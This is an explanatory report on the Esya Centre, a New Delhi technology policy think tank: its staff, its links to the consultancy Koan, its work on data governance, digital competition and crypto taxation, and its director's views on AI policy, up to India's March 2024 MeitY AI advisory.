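# The Esya Centre: a New Delhi technology policy think tank and its work on AI

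## What the Esya Centre is and who runs it

The Esya Centre is a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. It publishes research and commentary on how India regulates its digital economy, including personal data, competition between online platforms, telecoms, crypto assets and artificial intelligence. In late 2022 its office was in Soami Nagar South, in the south of the city, according to the front matter of Gautam's *Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (2022), one of the Centre's reports on crypto taxation. Its mission, according to the same front matter, is to "generate empirical research and inform thought leadership" that will prompt new kinds of policy. In the description of its podcast, *Access*, the Centre adds that it wants to build India's institutional capacity to produce policy ideas.

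Neither text commits the Centre to a view on how much the state should regulate. Press articles by its director, Meghna Bal, are less neutral. Her author page at the Indian news site ThePrint, *Posts by Meghna Bal*, lists a July 2022 piece headlined "Big isn't always bad" and a March 2024 piece whose headline criticises a draft competition bill for wielding "a sledgehammer where a scalpel is required". Editors may have written those headlines, but the articles' framing suggests that she favours lighter regulation.

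### Leadership and researchers

Bal is a lawyer who came to the Centre from industry. New America, an American think tank, profiled her while she was still a fellow at Esya. She had started as a junior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank, then set up and led the India office of Consensys, a blockchain company, before working on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company. She also worked as a technology policy consultant during her Esya fellowship. Her stated research interests were competition, telecoms and broadcasting, copyright, blockchain and AI.

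An author note at PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives Bal's next title as fellow and head of research. The International Institute of Communications, a debating forum for the communications industry and its regulators, lists her as director in its profile *Meghna Bal*. None of these profiles is dated, so the timing of her promotions is approximate. She was a fellow when the Centre's podcast interviewed her about state surveillance in 2021, and was still listed as one by the publisher of *The Dazzle of the Digital*, her 2022 book with Sharan on technology and politics in India. By April 2025 she was signing articles as director.

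Few other researchers at the Centre have been publicly named. Shohini Sengupta was a fellow in March 2019. Megha Bahree, a journalist, was a fellow in 2021 and early 2022 and hosted many of the podcast's interviews. Vikash Gautam wrote the December 2022 crypto report as an adjunct fellow. An undated ORF profile describes Noyanika Batta as a research assistant at the Centre who works on digital trade and on competition law as it applies to technology, and who was previously a senior associate at an Indian law firm. These names are too few to show how many people the Centre employs at any one time.

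### Founding, legal form and money

Neither of the Centre's self-descriptions gives its founding year, founders, legal form or funders. The front matter of the crypto report lists an author, a designer and a source of "knowledge support", the tax information service Taxsutra, but no funder. It does not explain what the support consisted of, and it would be a stretch to read it as sponsorship. An Indian non-profit can be a trust, a society or a company, and each registers with a different authority, so without knowing the Centre's legal form, an outsider who wants to see its accounts does not know whose records to search.

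The Centre existed by March 2019, when Sengupta spoke as an Esya fellow at FICCI FRAMES, an Indian business federation's media and entertainment conference. Her panel discussed whether media companies do better by specialising or by growing. Vivan Sharan, a partner in the consultancy Koan Advisory Group, moderated, and the other panellists came from A+E Networks, Sony Music, a ticketing start-up and a bank. Koan's blog lists the panel on the same page as Mishra's *Why armed escalation is not of interest* (2019), a newspaper column by one of the firm's analysts.

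Koan Advisory Group was active before this first record of the Centre. Its *Response to Draft Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations, 2018* (2018), a submission to India's telecom regulator about spam, refers to the firm's earlier work with the regulator on privacy and net neutrality. The Centre may have grown out of the consultancy, or the two may be separate bodies that drew on the same small circle of Delhi policy people. The dates fit both explanations equally well, and no public evidence settles which is correct.

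### The link with Koan

Koan Advisory Group calls itself a "public policy consulting firm focused on new and emerging technologies" in its *Response to TRAI CP Consultation Paper on "Assignment of Spectrum"* (2023). In a letter to the telecom regulator, *Response to Consultation Paper on Traffic Management Practices* (2020), the firm listed "continuous engagement of decision makers across industry and government" among its strengths. So its staff deal both with companies that have a stake in a policy and with the officials who write it.

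The firm's clients are known only by type. Sharan spends most of his time advising technology companies, international organisations and government bodies, according to *Vivan Sharan*, a profile by ORF, the think tank where he was once a visiting fellow. The nearest to a named client is the Motion Pictures Association, the trade body of the big American film studios. The blog page that carries Mishra's column states that Koan staff covered the 2019 FICCI conference "for" the association, but not whether the association paid for this.

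Two people, Bal and Sharan, connect the firm and the think tank. ThePrint describes Bal as the Centre's director "and an advisor to Koan", both on her author page and under her April 2025 article, *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*. *Vivan Sharan*, a profile from the India School on Internet Governance (inSIG), a training programme, lists Sharan as a partner in Koan who advises Fortune 500 companies and as a member of the Esya Centre's board. The profile is undated but mentions the 2022 book he wrote with Bal. Both were also at ORF earlier in their careers, though not necessarily at the same time.

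The two bodies have also shared a platform: the "ThePrint-Koan Advisory series" on ThePrint includes Bal's October 2022 article against using a new telecom bill to govern messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. Koan later made a closely related argument to the regulator, that internet communication services are not telecom services, in reply to parties that wanted the state to license them (Koan Advisory Group, 2024). A year earlier, it had opposed making internet services pay telecom operators for the traffic they generate (Koan Advisory Group, 2023). Large messaging and streaming companies have a commercial interest in both positions. In May 2026, the firm commented on a proposed framework for television channels delivered through apps (Koan Advisory Group, 2026).

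The Centre is not fully independent of the technology industry, because one of its board members earns a living partly by advising technology companies and its director advises the same consultancy, Koan. These ties are much weaker evidence that the industry influenced any particular report. No public document shows that Koan funds the Centre, or that a Koan client commissioned or altered its research, but outsiders cannot rule this out because the Centre's funders and Koan's clients are both unnamed. A sensible reader would check the Centre's data and methods carefully when a finding favours large technology companies, but would not reject the finding just because of a shared board member.

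The Centre's descriptions of itself do not mention Koan. Disclosure in the press has been uneven. The note under the ThePrint article gives both of Bal's roles. *Grok* (Bal, 2025), an article on the same subject that the site BasisPoint Insight published a day earlier, has an author note that gives the directorship but not the consultancy. Publications often write these notes themselves, so Bal may not be responsible for the omission.

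### What the Centre publishes

The Centre's longest publications are its Special Issues, a numbered series of research reports. The crypto tax report of December 2022, No. 208, is structured like an economics working paper. It opens with highlights, followed by data and method, statistical estimates, recommendations to the government and an annexure on technique. The general press has covered at least one of these studies, a later report on the same tax, which is the subject of a news story listed on ThePrint's *think tanks* page.

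The Centre also produces shorter work alongside the series. A job notice for a research fellow, posted on the Indian legal education site LawSikho, lists the duties as writing long reports, issue briefs, consultation responses, blogs and opinion articles, and helping to design surveys. A consultation response is a submission to a ministry or regulator that has invited comments on a draft. The notice comes from a third party, so it is weaker evidence than the Centre's own pages, but it suggests that the staff write for officials and newspaper readers as well as other researchers.

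Much of the Centre's public presence on AI consists of press articles, which should be considered separately. Bal had written 15 for ThePrint by December 2025. Of the ten most recent, from July 2022 to April 2025, five are about AI, three about competition in digital markets and two about telecoms. ThePrint marks her April 2025 article "Views are personal". It is good evidence of what the Centre's director thinks, but a position Bal argues for in a newspaper is not necessarily the Centre's. A Special Issue published under the Centre's name should be weighed differently.

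The podcast, "Access", has 19 episodes on Apple's podcast service. Its best documented part is an interview series called "The Impact", which began in August 2021 and which the Centre made partly with The Bastion, an Indian online publication. Some episodes are close to industry concerns. In one, a policy adviser from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, discusses what it takes for technology companies to do business in India. Other episodes are about state power over citizens. Bahree spoke to journalists from Kashmir and Arunachal Pradesh about government internet shutdowns. Bal discussed the Pegasus spyware affair, and a former Chief Election Commissioner joined an episode on linking voter rolls to Aadhaar, the national identity number. These subjects suggest that the Centre does not exist purely to serve corporate clients, although technology companies also have reasons to dislike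 shutdowns and surveillance orders.

### MeitY, advisories and safe harbour

The Centre addresses most of its arguments about the internet and AI, directly or indirectly, to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), India's lead ministry for technology regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that MeitY favoured a "light touch" on AI while other parts of the government wanted more control. One official suggested to Carnegie's researchers that the ministry had issued its much-criticised AI notice of March 2024 under another agency's influence. A MeitY document may therefore reflect a struggle inside the government more than a settled ministry view.

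The legal force of such a document depends on its type. Parliament passes statutes, the most relevant here being the Information Technology Act, 2000. A ministry can use powers granted by a statute to make rules that bind companies, and MeitY's main set for online platforms dates from 2021. In an advisory, the ministry tells companies what it expects of them, but this creates no new legal duty by itself. India's AI guidelines are also non-binding, and the lawyer Pawan Duggal told the German broadcaster DW that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring them.

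Events in 2026 show the other two levels. In February the government issued binding rules on AI content that set a three-hour deadline for taking material down and gave companies nine days to adapt their products, according to an article listed by ThePrint. In June the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India needed a new law specifically for AI. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) described this as a break with the government's earlier stance.

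An advisory can worry a company more than its legal status would suggest because of safe harbour, the protection from liability for users' content that section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries. Indian law distinguishes intermediaries, which carry or host what other people create, from publishers, who create content and answer for it. To keep the protection, an intermediary must stay almost entirely out of making the content, as Bal explains in the ThePrint article. It must also tell users what they may not post and, under rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 rules, make reasonable efforts to keep prohibited material off the service. The protection also depends on what ThePrint, in a summary of an article on gig companies, calls the "actual knowledge" standard. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a platform has such knowledge once it receives a court order or a government notification.

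Suppose a social media user posts a false claim that a named shopkeeper sells stolen phones. The shopkeeper can sue the user for defamation, but safe harbour protects the platform because it only hosted the post. If a court orders the platform to remove the post and it refuses, it loses that protection, and the shopkeeper can try to hold it liable too. A court would still have to find that the platform had broken some law. Safe harbour would not protect a newspaper that printed the same claim in its own report.

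Losing safe harbour is a serious threat to a platform with millions of posts a day, which gives the ministry leverage. Policy Circle's *Grok episode*, a commentary on obscene images from the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, lists the credible threat of losing this protection among the tools that would make platforms obey existing rules. An advisory on how MeitY interprets those rules relies on the same threat. A company that disagrees with the ministry's interpretation can ignore the advisory, but it may then have to defend its safe harbour in court.

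## Research on data governance and digital markets up to 2024

The Esya Centre's earlier research covered who may use data, when the state may read private messages, and whether India should write special competition rules for large online platforms. Most of it is legal and economic argument based on published material. The crypto tax reports contain new estimates, so they give outsiders the best chance to check the Centre's calculations.

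### Non-personal data

In 2020 a MeitY expert committee proposed a framework for non-personal data, which is data that does not directly identify anyone. The term covers data that was never about people, such as climate readings, and data about people with the names removed, such as health records. The committee feared that foreign companies held so much data that Indian start-ups could not compete. It wanted to make companies share some of their data, under a new regulator called the Non-Personal Data Authority.

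In the Esya Centre's *Response to the Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data* (2020), its legal research team opposed the committee's proposals for compulsory data sharing and a new regulator. The team asked what market failure the sharing would correct, and argued that a large stock of data need not shut out rivals, because many firms can use the same data at once and data loses its value quickly. As evidence, it noted that PhonePe had outperformed Google Pay in payments and that Zomato and Swiggy led food delivery despite Uber Eats. PhonePe is a poor example of a start-up beating a giant, since it belonged to Flipkart, which Walmart controlled.

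The legal argument is better. Indian copyright law protects databases that show some creativity, and courts have protected some datasets as trade secrets, so an order to hand over data could conflict with existing rights. The Centre preferred voluntary licences at prices the parties negotiate, with model contracts or tax breaks to encourage them. This favours the companies that already hold the data, because they can refuse to share it.

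The committee's revised draft dropped compulsory sharing between businesses and discussed the overlap with copyright. The Centre had pressed both points, but it was not the only respondent, so its influence is hard to judge. The draft would still have required companies to supply "high-value datasets" for public use. Trustees, either government bodies or non-profits, would request the data on behalf of a community.

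The Esya Centre's *Response to the Second Draft Report by the Committee of Experts* (January 2021) asked whether India needed such a law yet and urged the committee to commission studies first. It also found a contradiction in the committee's legal reasoning, which relied on eminent domain (the state's power to take private property for public use in return for compensation) while accepting that Indian law creates no property right in data.

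The Centre also raised practical objections. The committee defined a community so loosely that everyone playing an online game at the same moment would count as one. The health ministry could both hold data on diabetes patients and act as their trustee. A company could avoid the sharing rules by opting its users out of anonymisation by default, which would keep their records under personal data law. The Centre recommended limiting high-value datasets to public data at first and setting up a forum where existing regulators could coordinate.

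Mohit Chawdhry, a researcher at the Centre, raised similar doubts for general readers in a two-part series on the committee's report, listed on The Bastion's *Data Protection* page. The first article was titled "Do We Really Need Another Data Regulator?"

### Personal data and private messages

In its two replies to the committee, the Centre also argued that anonymised personal data should stay under the personal data bill then before Parliament and its planned Data Protection Authority, because researchers can often re-identify people by matching an anonymised dataset with public records. The Authority's job would be to protect privacy, whereas the committee's proposed regulator would exist mainly to extract economic value from data.

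Experts drafted a first version of the bill in 2018, and the government introduced its own in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*. The government withdrew that bill after a parliamentary committee reported on it in December 2021. Until India had a new law, the Information Technology Act governed companies' use of personal data, according to PRS Legislative Research, which briefs legislators.

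Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023. The Act covers digital data about identifiable people and does not include the separate regime for anonymised records that the Centre had argued for. It set up a Data Protection Board in place of the planned authority, but did not create the non-personal data regulator that the Centre had opposed.

The Esya Centre's concern about cross-border data was cost. It argued in 2021 that if India claimed sovereign rights over data, companies would have to separate Indian citizens' records from everyone else's, which would be expensive and sometimes impossible. In its first reply, four months earlier, it had warned that giving foreign firms' data only to Indian companies would discourage foreign investment. Section 16 of the DPDP Act is fairly permissive, letting companies send personal data abroad except to countries that the government restricts, but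 it does not settle the Centre's point, which was about non-personal data.

In its 2020 reply, the Centre also warned that the committee would give the government very broad access to datasets without addressing the risk of surveillance, such as discriminatory profiling. The DPDP Act leaves a similar gap for personal data, because section 17 allows the government to exempt its own agencies. An exemption frees an agency from privacy duties but does not oblige a messaging company to break its encryption, so *The Encryption Dilemma*, an article by the digital rights group SFLC.in, goes too far in treating it as practically a power to read encrypted messages. A separate rule did require social media platforms to make encrypted messages traceable, but the Carnegie Endowment reported that litigation had put it on hold as of November 2023.

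The government's 2022 draft telecom bill would have required internet communication services to get a telecom licence and allowed the government to intercept messages in an emergency or on public safety grounds, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Indian Telecommunication Bill, 2022*. The headline of Bal's October 2022 article was that India wants to monitor communication apps, "But telecom bill not the answer".

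A month later, Bal, Debroy and colleagues (2022) argued more fully against licensing in *Devising an Emerging Market Perspective for Competition Regulation in the Digital Age*, a joint report by ORF and the Centre. They noted that the telecom regulator had considered licensing these apps in 2018 and decided against it. The regulator had found that calls over an app and calls over a telecom network were not substitutes, and that the apps increased demand for the operators' data services. Bal, Debroy and colleagues also asked how an app could meet a duty to serve areas without internet coverage, and who would pay for compliance. Their arguments concern cost and competition and do not address the privacy of messages.

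The 2023 version of the bill no longer named internet messaging services, but The Quint noted that it could still apply to apps such as WhatsApp. Bal welcomed the bill in December 2023 in a ThePrint article whose headline called it "fit for the digital age". Parliament passed it that month, still with a power to intercept messages. Her approval is much easier to explain if her main objection to the 2022 draft had been licensing rather than monitoring.

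### Advance rules for large platforms

India's Competition Act, 2002 applies mostly after the fact (*ex post*). A company may dominate a market, but the Competition Commission of India (CCI) can investigate and punish it for abusing that position. Europe's Digital Markets Act of 2022 adds rules that apply in advance (*ex ante*). Certain large platforms, designated as "gatekeepers", must follow a set of requirements and prohibitions, and regulators don't have to prove harm in each case.

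In its 2020 reply on non-personal data, the Centre had accepted that some such rules were needed, for example platform neutrality, which would require digital businesses to deal with each other on fair and non-discriminatory terms. By October 2021, however, it was warning that advance rules are risky because nobody can predict how technology markets will develop, according to MediaNews4U's summary of *First Principles for Competition Regulation in the Digital Economy*. Bal went further in July 2022, describing the European law in ThePrint's *Big isn't always bad* as an attempt to curb the economic freedom of large digital companies.

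The joint report with ORF sets out the case in the most detail. It grew out of a discussion among officials, companies, academics and consumer groups. One of its four editors, Bibek Debroy, chaired the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council. Bal and colleagues presented the report as a set of questions without preferred answers, though most of the questions lean against the European model.

Bal and colleagues disputed the idea that the company with the most data must win. TikTok overtook Facebook as the world's most downloaded app in 2021, although several regulators considered Facebook dominant. When India banned TikTok in 2020, local imitators appeared, but two years later none had come close to its popularity. They took this as a sign that data markets are unpredictable. A supporter of advance rules could argue from the same facts that newcomers struggle to win users from established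 platforms, even after a ban has removed the biggest rival.

The report also linked strict competition policy to weak industry. In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger of the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom. Critics said this left both companies less able to compete with a much larger Chinese rival. Only five of the world's 50 most valuable technology companies were European. But the Digital Markets Act had only just passed when the report came out, so the Act cannot explain why Europe had so few.

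As an alternative, Bal and colleagues suggested interim orders, which the CCI can issue before it finishes a case. In one case they described, the travel site MakeMyTrip and its partner Goibibo had removed two budget hotel chains, FabHotels and Treebo, under an exclusive deal with their competitor OYO. The CCI ordered the sites to list the chains again while the case continued. A complainant seeking such an order must meet a test set by the Supreme Court in 2010, which includes showing a high likelihood of irreparable damage or definite harm to competition. The test protects platforms from bans on harmless conduct, but it also requires a small company to gather strong evidence while it is losing customers. The report acknowledged that the CCI uses interim orders sparingly.

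The main argument for advance rules is speed. According to the India Foundation, the government's Committee on Digital Competition Law proposed them after finding enforcement under the existing Act much too slow. ProMarket's *Assessing India's Ex Ante Framework for Competition in Digital Markets* (2024) adds that start-ups have little bargaining power against the platforms they depend on. The Esya Centre had itself provided evidence of slow enforcement in 2020, when it described the CCI as short-staffed and constantly delayed. It wanted the regulator strengthened before new laws were added. Without a stronger regulator, interim orders are also unlikely to come quickly.

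The Ministry of Corporate Affairs published the draft Digital Competition Bill on 12 March 2024 (IMPRI, *India's Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*). The bill would have placed advance duties on "systemically significant digital enterprises", the Indian counterpart of gatekeepers. Bal's article comparing the bill to a sledgehammer appeared six days later. Some commentators who wanted new rules also had doubts about the draft. Business Standard (2024) called an update "surely necessary" but warned that companies could face parallel inquiries under two laws. Ganesh, Yadav and Pathak (2025), in *The Indian draft digital competition bill and report*, wanted clearer obligations and a better-equipped regulator.

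According to Moneycontrol's *Centre mulling to drop 'ex-ante' regulations from revised Digital Competition Bill* (2025), the government withdrew the draft in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and by August 2025 it was considering a revised bill without the advance rules. ("Centre" in that headline means the central government.) The India Forum's *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (2026) calls for reviving the bill to deal with large companies' dominance of the AI supply chain, while a guest writer in The Week (2026) asked in September for a proportionate framework. So far India has not copied Europe, which is the outcome Bal wanted, but the companies' lobbying is a more likely cause than her articles.

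### The crypto tax reports

In February 2022 the government announced a 30 per cent tax on crypto gains, a ban on offsetting losses against them, and the 1 per cent TDS, which took effect that July. Vikash Gautam studied the effects in a series of Special Issues. In the first, published in December 2022, Gautam estimated that about $3.85 billion of trading and 1.7 million users had moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October.

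The second report is weak. Gautam (2023), in *Impact of VDA Tax Architecture on Risk Exposure of Indian Investors*, concluded that TDS had doubled investors' chance of a loss on Indian exchanges relative to foreign ones. But the calculation measured how much trading volumes fluctuated relative to their average, not investors' returns. Thin trading can make it harder to sell at a good price, but that does not show that losses became twice as likely.

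The third report, *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023), combined app and web statistics, trading data, offers from nearly 14,000 traders on three foreign platforms, and a survey of executives at seven Indian exchanges. Gautam estimated that 3 to 5 million users had moved to foreign platforms. This estimate assumes that Indians would otherwise have followed world trends.

To isolate the tax's effect, Gautam compared Indians' use of domestic exchanges with their use of foreign ones, before and after each tax change. This design exaggerates the effect if people switch between the two. If ten users leave an Indian exchange for a foreign one, the Indian exchange loses ten users, but the gap between the exchanges changes by twenty. The direction of the finding is still credible, because use of domestic exchanges fell much further than crypto use in the rest of the world.

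The revenue claim depends on several estimates. Gautam started from $52 million of daily trading by Indians on Binance, the largest foreign exchange, and scaled it up using Binance's share of web traffic. Over 458 days to October 2023, this came to about Rs 3.5 lakh crore (3.5 trillion rupees) of foreign trades. TDS at 1 per cent would have been about Rs 3,500 crore (35 billion rupees), and nearly all of it went uncollected.

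Gautam converted dollars at 88 rupees, while the December 2022 report's figures imply about 83, which would cut the total by roughly 6 per cent. The $52 million is also about six times the daily value of the direct trades between users that Gautam recorded on Binance. The difference appears to come from the executives' survey, which Gautam used to relate those direct trades to total trading. If so, most of the headline figure depends on the judgement of companies that wanted the tax reduced.

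Even if the estimate is right, the Centre's proposed rate of 0.01 per cent would not recover the missing TDS. The table applies both rates to Gautam's trading estimates.

| Where Indians traded | Trades (Rs crore) | TDS at 1% (Rs crore) | TDS at 0.01% (Rs crore) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indian exchanges | 24,929 | 249 | 2.5 |
| Foreign exchanges | 350,065 | 3,501 | 35 |
| Total | 374,994 | 3,750 | 37.5 |

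The government collected Rs 258 crore. If every trade made abroad moved back to India at the lower rate, it would collect less than a sixth of that. Trading would have to grow about sevenfold for TDS receipts to reach Rs 258 crore again.

TDS is an advance payment that traders can set against their final tax bill, so uncollected TDS is not the same as lost revenue. The case for the cut therefore rests on traceability and on the tax on gains. TDS mainly shows the tax office who is trading, and as Gautam argued, a tiny deduction or an annual report from exchanges could do that too. The reform could also pay for itself fairly easily. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the lost TDS would be replaced by taxing about Rs 730 crore of new gains, equal to only 0.2 per cent of the estimated foreign trades. The recommendation depends partly on how much tax on gains is being lost, but the report's most prominent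 figure does not measure this. Gautam called the loss significant and left its size to future research.

None of the three reports names a sponsor. Gautam thanked Taxsutra again in the second report, and in the third thanked the Bharat Web3 Association, an industry body, for help with the survey. The third report also recommended blocking foreign platforms that do not comply, which would help Indian exchanges as well as the tax office. The government had not adopted the 0.01 per cent rate by December 2024, when the Esya Centre estimated uncollected TDS at more than Rs 6,000 crore.

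## Positions on AI in 2023 and 2024

The only known record of the Centre's thinking on AI in 2023 and 2024 is four articles that Meghna Bal wrote for ThePrint, in February and September 2023 and January and March 2024. No AI paper, submission or event under the Centre's own name is known from these years, though there may have been some.

The February 2023 article is better evidence of the Centre's views than the January 2024 one. Its author note describes Bal as a fellow at the Centre and a consultant for Koan Advisory Group. The 2024 note mentions only Koan, and that article belongs to the series that Koan ran with ThePrint. Both notes say the views are personal.

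### Computing power and the IndiaAI Mission

In *India’s place in AI race is tied to supercomputers*, published in ThePrint three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bal argued that Indian policy was addressing a shortage of data when data was plentiful and computing power was scarce. Government drafts of 2019 and 2022 had treated data as the key to AI. Bal's argument fits the Centre's earlier opposition to compulsory data sharing, which also rested on the claim that newcomers could do without the large companies' data.

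Bal's evidence on data was mixed. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, or the Pile, a collection of academic papers, Wikipedia articles and books. Bal also cited research in which models generated their own training data and improved by up to 33 per cent, and suggested that such methods might make the argument for access to data "null and void". But the Pile is mostly in English, so it is of limited use in building a model for Hindi or Tamil speakers. It also included Books3, a set of almost 200,000 books, many of them used without their authors' consent. A year later, Bal expected AI companies to remove unauthorised material from their training data, which would make good data harder to find.

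The case on computing was stronger. In November 2022 India had two of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and none in the top 100, whereas Microsoft claimed that the one it had built for OpenAI would rank fifth. Bal also argued that industry drives supercomputer use in most countries, while in India it is driven by research institutions, which may lack the means to turn computing into commercial products. Parliament of India records largely support this description of India. Most of the machines they list as installed under the National Supercomputing Mission, a government programme that began in 2015, are at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and other public institutes.

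In the article, Bal suggested that India "may consider" incentives for companies to take part in developing supercomputers. Bal did not propose moving any existing machine, although the headline calls for taking supercomputers from the IITs and giving them to the private sector.

The plan as the headline described it would have been a bad idea. Scientists use these computers for work with little commercial value, and Deccan Herald's *Supercomputers* mentions weather forecasting, astronomy and materials science. The machines were also too small to make much difference to AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. The whole supercomputing mission had a capacity of 24.83 petaflops in early 2024, so it would have needed about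 147 days at full capacity, running nothing else, to do the same work. A typical IIT machine of 838 teraflops (0.838 petaflops) would have needed almost 12 years. These figures are rough because supercomputer ratings and AI training use different levels of numerical precision, but they show why India needed new computers more than a change in who owned the existing ones.

The government did turn to the private sector when it launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to The Hitavada's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Eroding Social Trust*. The mission was to provide at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, through a public-private partnership. Kumar (2024), in *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy*, called this a departure from past practice. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, later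 told an industry summit that the government would pay up to half the cost of the infrastructure, as reported in *Government to fund up to 50 per cent of AI compute infrastructure*.

This is close to what Bal had suggested, but there is no evidence that her newspaper article influenced it. By October 2023 start-ups and chief executives were petitioning the government for computing power, and officials were considering a shared cluster of 25,000 GPUs, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023). These petitions are a more likely cause than her article.

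The government also did not follow part of her advice. Bal wanted policy to shift away from data, but PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists better access to datasets, as well as computing, among the mission's aims. The older supercomputing programme continued too, and later reached 37 machines with a total of 40 petaflops, open to academics and start-ups, according to Digital India's *37 supercomputers with a total computing power of 40 Petaflops deployed*. The official target had been 66 petaflops by 2025.

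Bal doubted that India would reach the frontier of AI soon, and the mission's planned computing power supports that view. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Meta alone expected to have computing power equal to 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2025. India's planned 10,000 GPUs would amount to one-sixtieth of that, even if all of them were H100s.

### Deepfakes and the forecasts for 2024

Bal's September 2023 article, as headlined on ThePrint, argued that deepfakes "can cause geopolitical rifts" and that the state should fund the detection of manipulated videos. There is a reasonable economic case for this. If a fake video of a prime minister sets off a quarrel between two countries, the platform that carried it suffers very little of the damage, so companies will probably spend too little on detection by themselves. Another article on ThePrint also proposed funding research into detection, along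 with duties to verify identities and label altered material.

Detection is hard to rely on because forgers learn from it. LSE (2020) noted that each time researchers found a flaw that gave deepfakes away, better software removed it. Telangana Today makes the same point about newer fakes, and adds that a platform may be too slow or too indifferent to act even when someone has identified a video as false. People can't be relied on to catch what detection misses either. The Wire's *To Deepfake Is Human, to Detect Is Divine* cites the long history of lie detection as a warning, since even trained observers do poorly at it.

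Public funding could still be useful. If detectors go out of date quickly, a one-off grant would achieve very little, but a permanent laboratory could keep updating them. It could also help when a slow answer is still useful, such as when a foreign ministry needs to check whether a recording is real before responding. Stopping a fake from spreading in its first hour is much harder. Four IITs were working on deepfake detection by July 2026, according to The Hitavada, though nothing connects their work to Bal's proposal.

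Her next article, *2024 will be the year of AI. Here’s what to expect* in ThePrint, was mostly forecasts. Bal predicted that deepfakes would be "everywhere" in 2024 because India and the United States were both holding elections. As evidence, she cited a sting by the news channel India Today, whose reporters had met the "political manager" of a Delhi marketing agency. He told them the usual request was to change the words of a politician's speech.

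From this Bal concluded that most of the problem lay offline, with the firms that make the fakes, and that no regulation or advisory would work until all such firms had been found and shut down. That is too strict a test, because rules for platforms can reduce the number of people who see a fake without stopping anyone from making it, just as spam filters help even though spammers still operate. One agency is also weak evidence of where most deepfakes come from. Bal was already sceptical of MeitY's advisories before March 2024, as she was writing about the ministry's notice of late December 2023, which reminded social media companies of their duties on misinformation.

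It is hard to say how accurate the forecast was. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened in March 2024 to check suspicious recordings that people sent it on WhatsApp. It received hundreds of audio and video files around the election, according to ThePrint. That is a small number for a country with more than 900 million voters, but it includes only what people chose to send in.

On copyright, Bal expected the lawsuits against OpenAI to end in one-time settlements rather than continuing royalties. A music service can count how often users play a song and pay the artist each time, but there is almost no way to tell which training texts contributed to a chatbot's answer.

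This is a good argument against per-use royalties, but royalties can work differently. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment", according to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Developers would pay royalties to a copyright society, which would distribute them among rights holders, as Policy Circle's *AI copyright challenge* explains. This scheme needs a formula for dividing the money but does not need to trace each answer to its sources.

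Bal took no side in the argument over whether India should build large language models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, thought a country with limited resources should build small models for particular tasks. Mukesh Ambani, who chairs Reliance Industries, wanted large ones trained on Indian languages and had made a deal with Nvidia for the hardware. In describing the costs, Bal repeated an outdated claim that India had no supercomputer in the global top 100. AIRAWAT, a government AI machine in Pune, had come 75th in the 2023 ranking, according to the government's press office, PIB.

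### What the March 2024 advisory required

The government had given companies little reason to expect AI controls. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, though a MeitY blueprint from around the same time mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the advisory of 1 March 2024 "jolted the industry".

The notice covered all intermediaries and platforms, according to the law firm JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models*. Its most contested sentence required companies to have the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*. Companies also had to label such models as possibly fallible.

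The ministry also told companies to make sure that their systems did not spread bias, discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and to attach identifying metadata to synthetic media, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms*. Companies had to use a pop-up to warn users that answers might be wrong. The ministry wanted them to comply immediately.

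Google's Gemini angered the Indian government with its answer to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which seems to have prompted the AI advisory. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connected the advisory to this episode and to growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national election. That would explain why the advisory combined election integrity and bias with a rule about untested software.

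Bal's article appeared on 6 March, five days after the notice. Its headline on ThePrint describes AI governance as "a delicate dance between innovation & oversight" and gives the advisory as an example. The wording is milder than her headline about the competition bill twelve days later, which mentioned a sledgehammer, and milder than much of what others wrote about the advisory that week.

### Did MeitY have the power to require permission?

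The most serious objection to the advisory was that it introduced a licence for AI models without a legal basis. Lawyers quoted in Achiverai's *GenAI advisory*, a reposted press report, could not tell which legal provision the ministry was relying on. ISAS (2024), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, noted that the advisory was not directly based on an existing law, which left the consequences of ignoring it unclear.

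The ministry did point to a source of authority when it told companies to carry out due diligence under the 2021 rules for intermediaries, as reported in Beebom's *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval; What are the Implications?*. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act makes due diligence a condition of safe harbour, and also requires intermediaries to follow guidelines that the central government "may prescribe". The ministry can therefore attach conditions to safe harbour, but only through rules, because the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. The government must put rules before Parliament, which can change or cancel them. An advisory does not go through that process, so it cannot add a condition.

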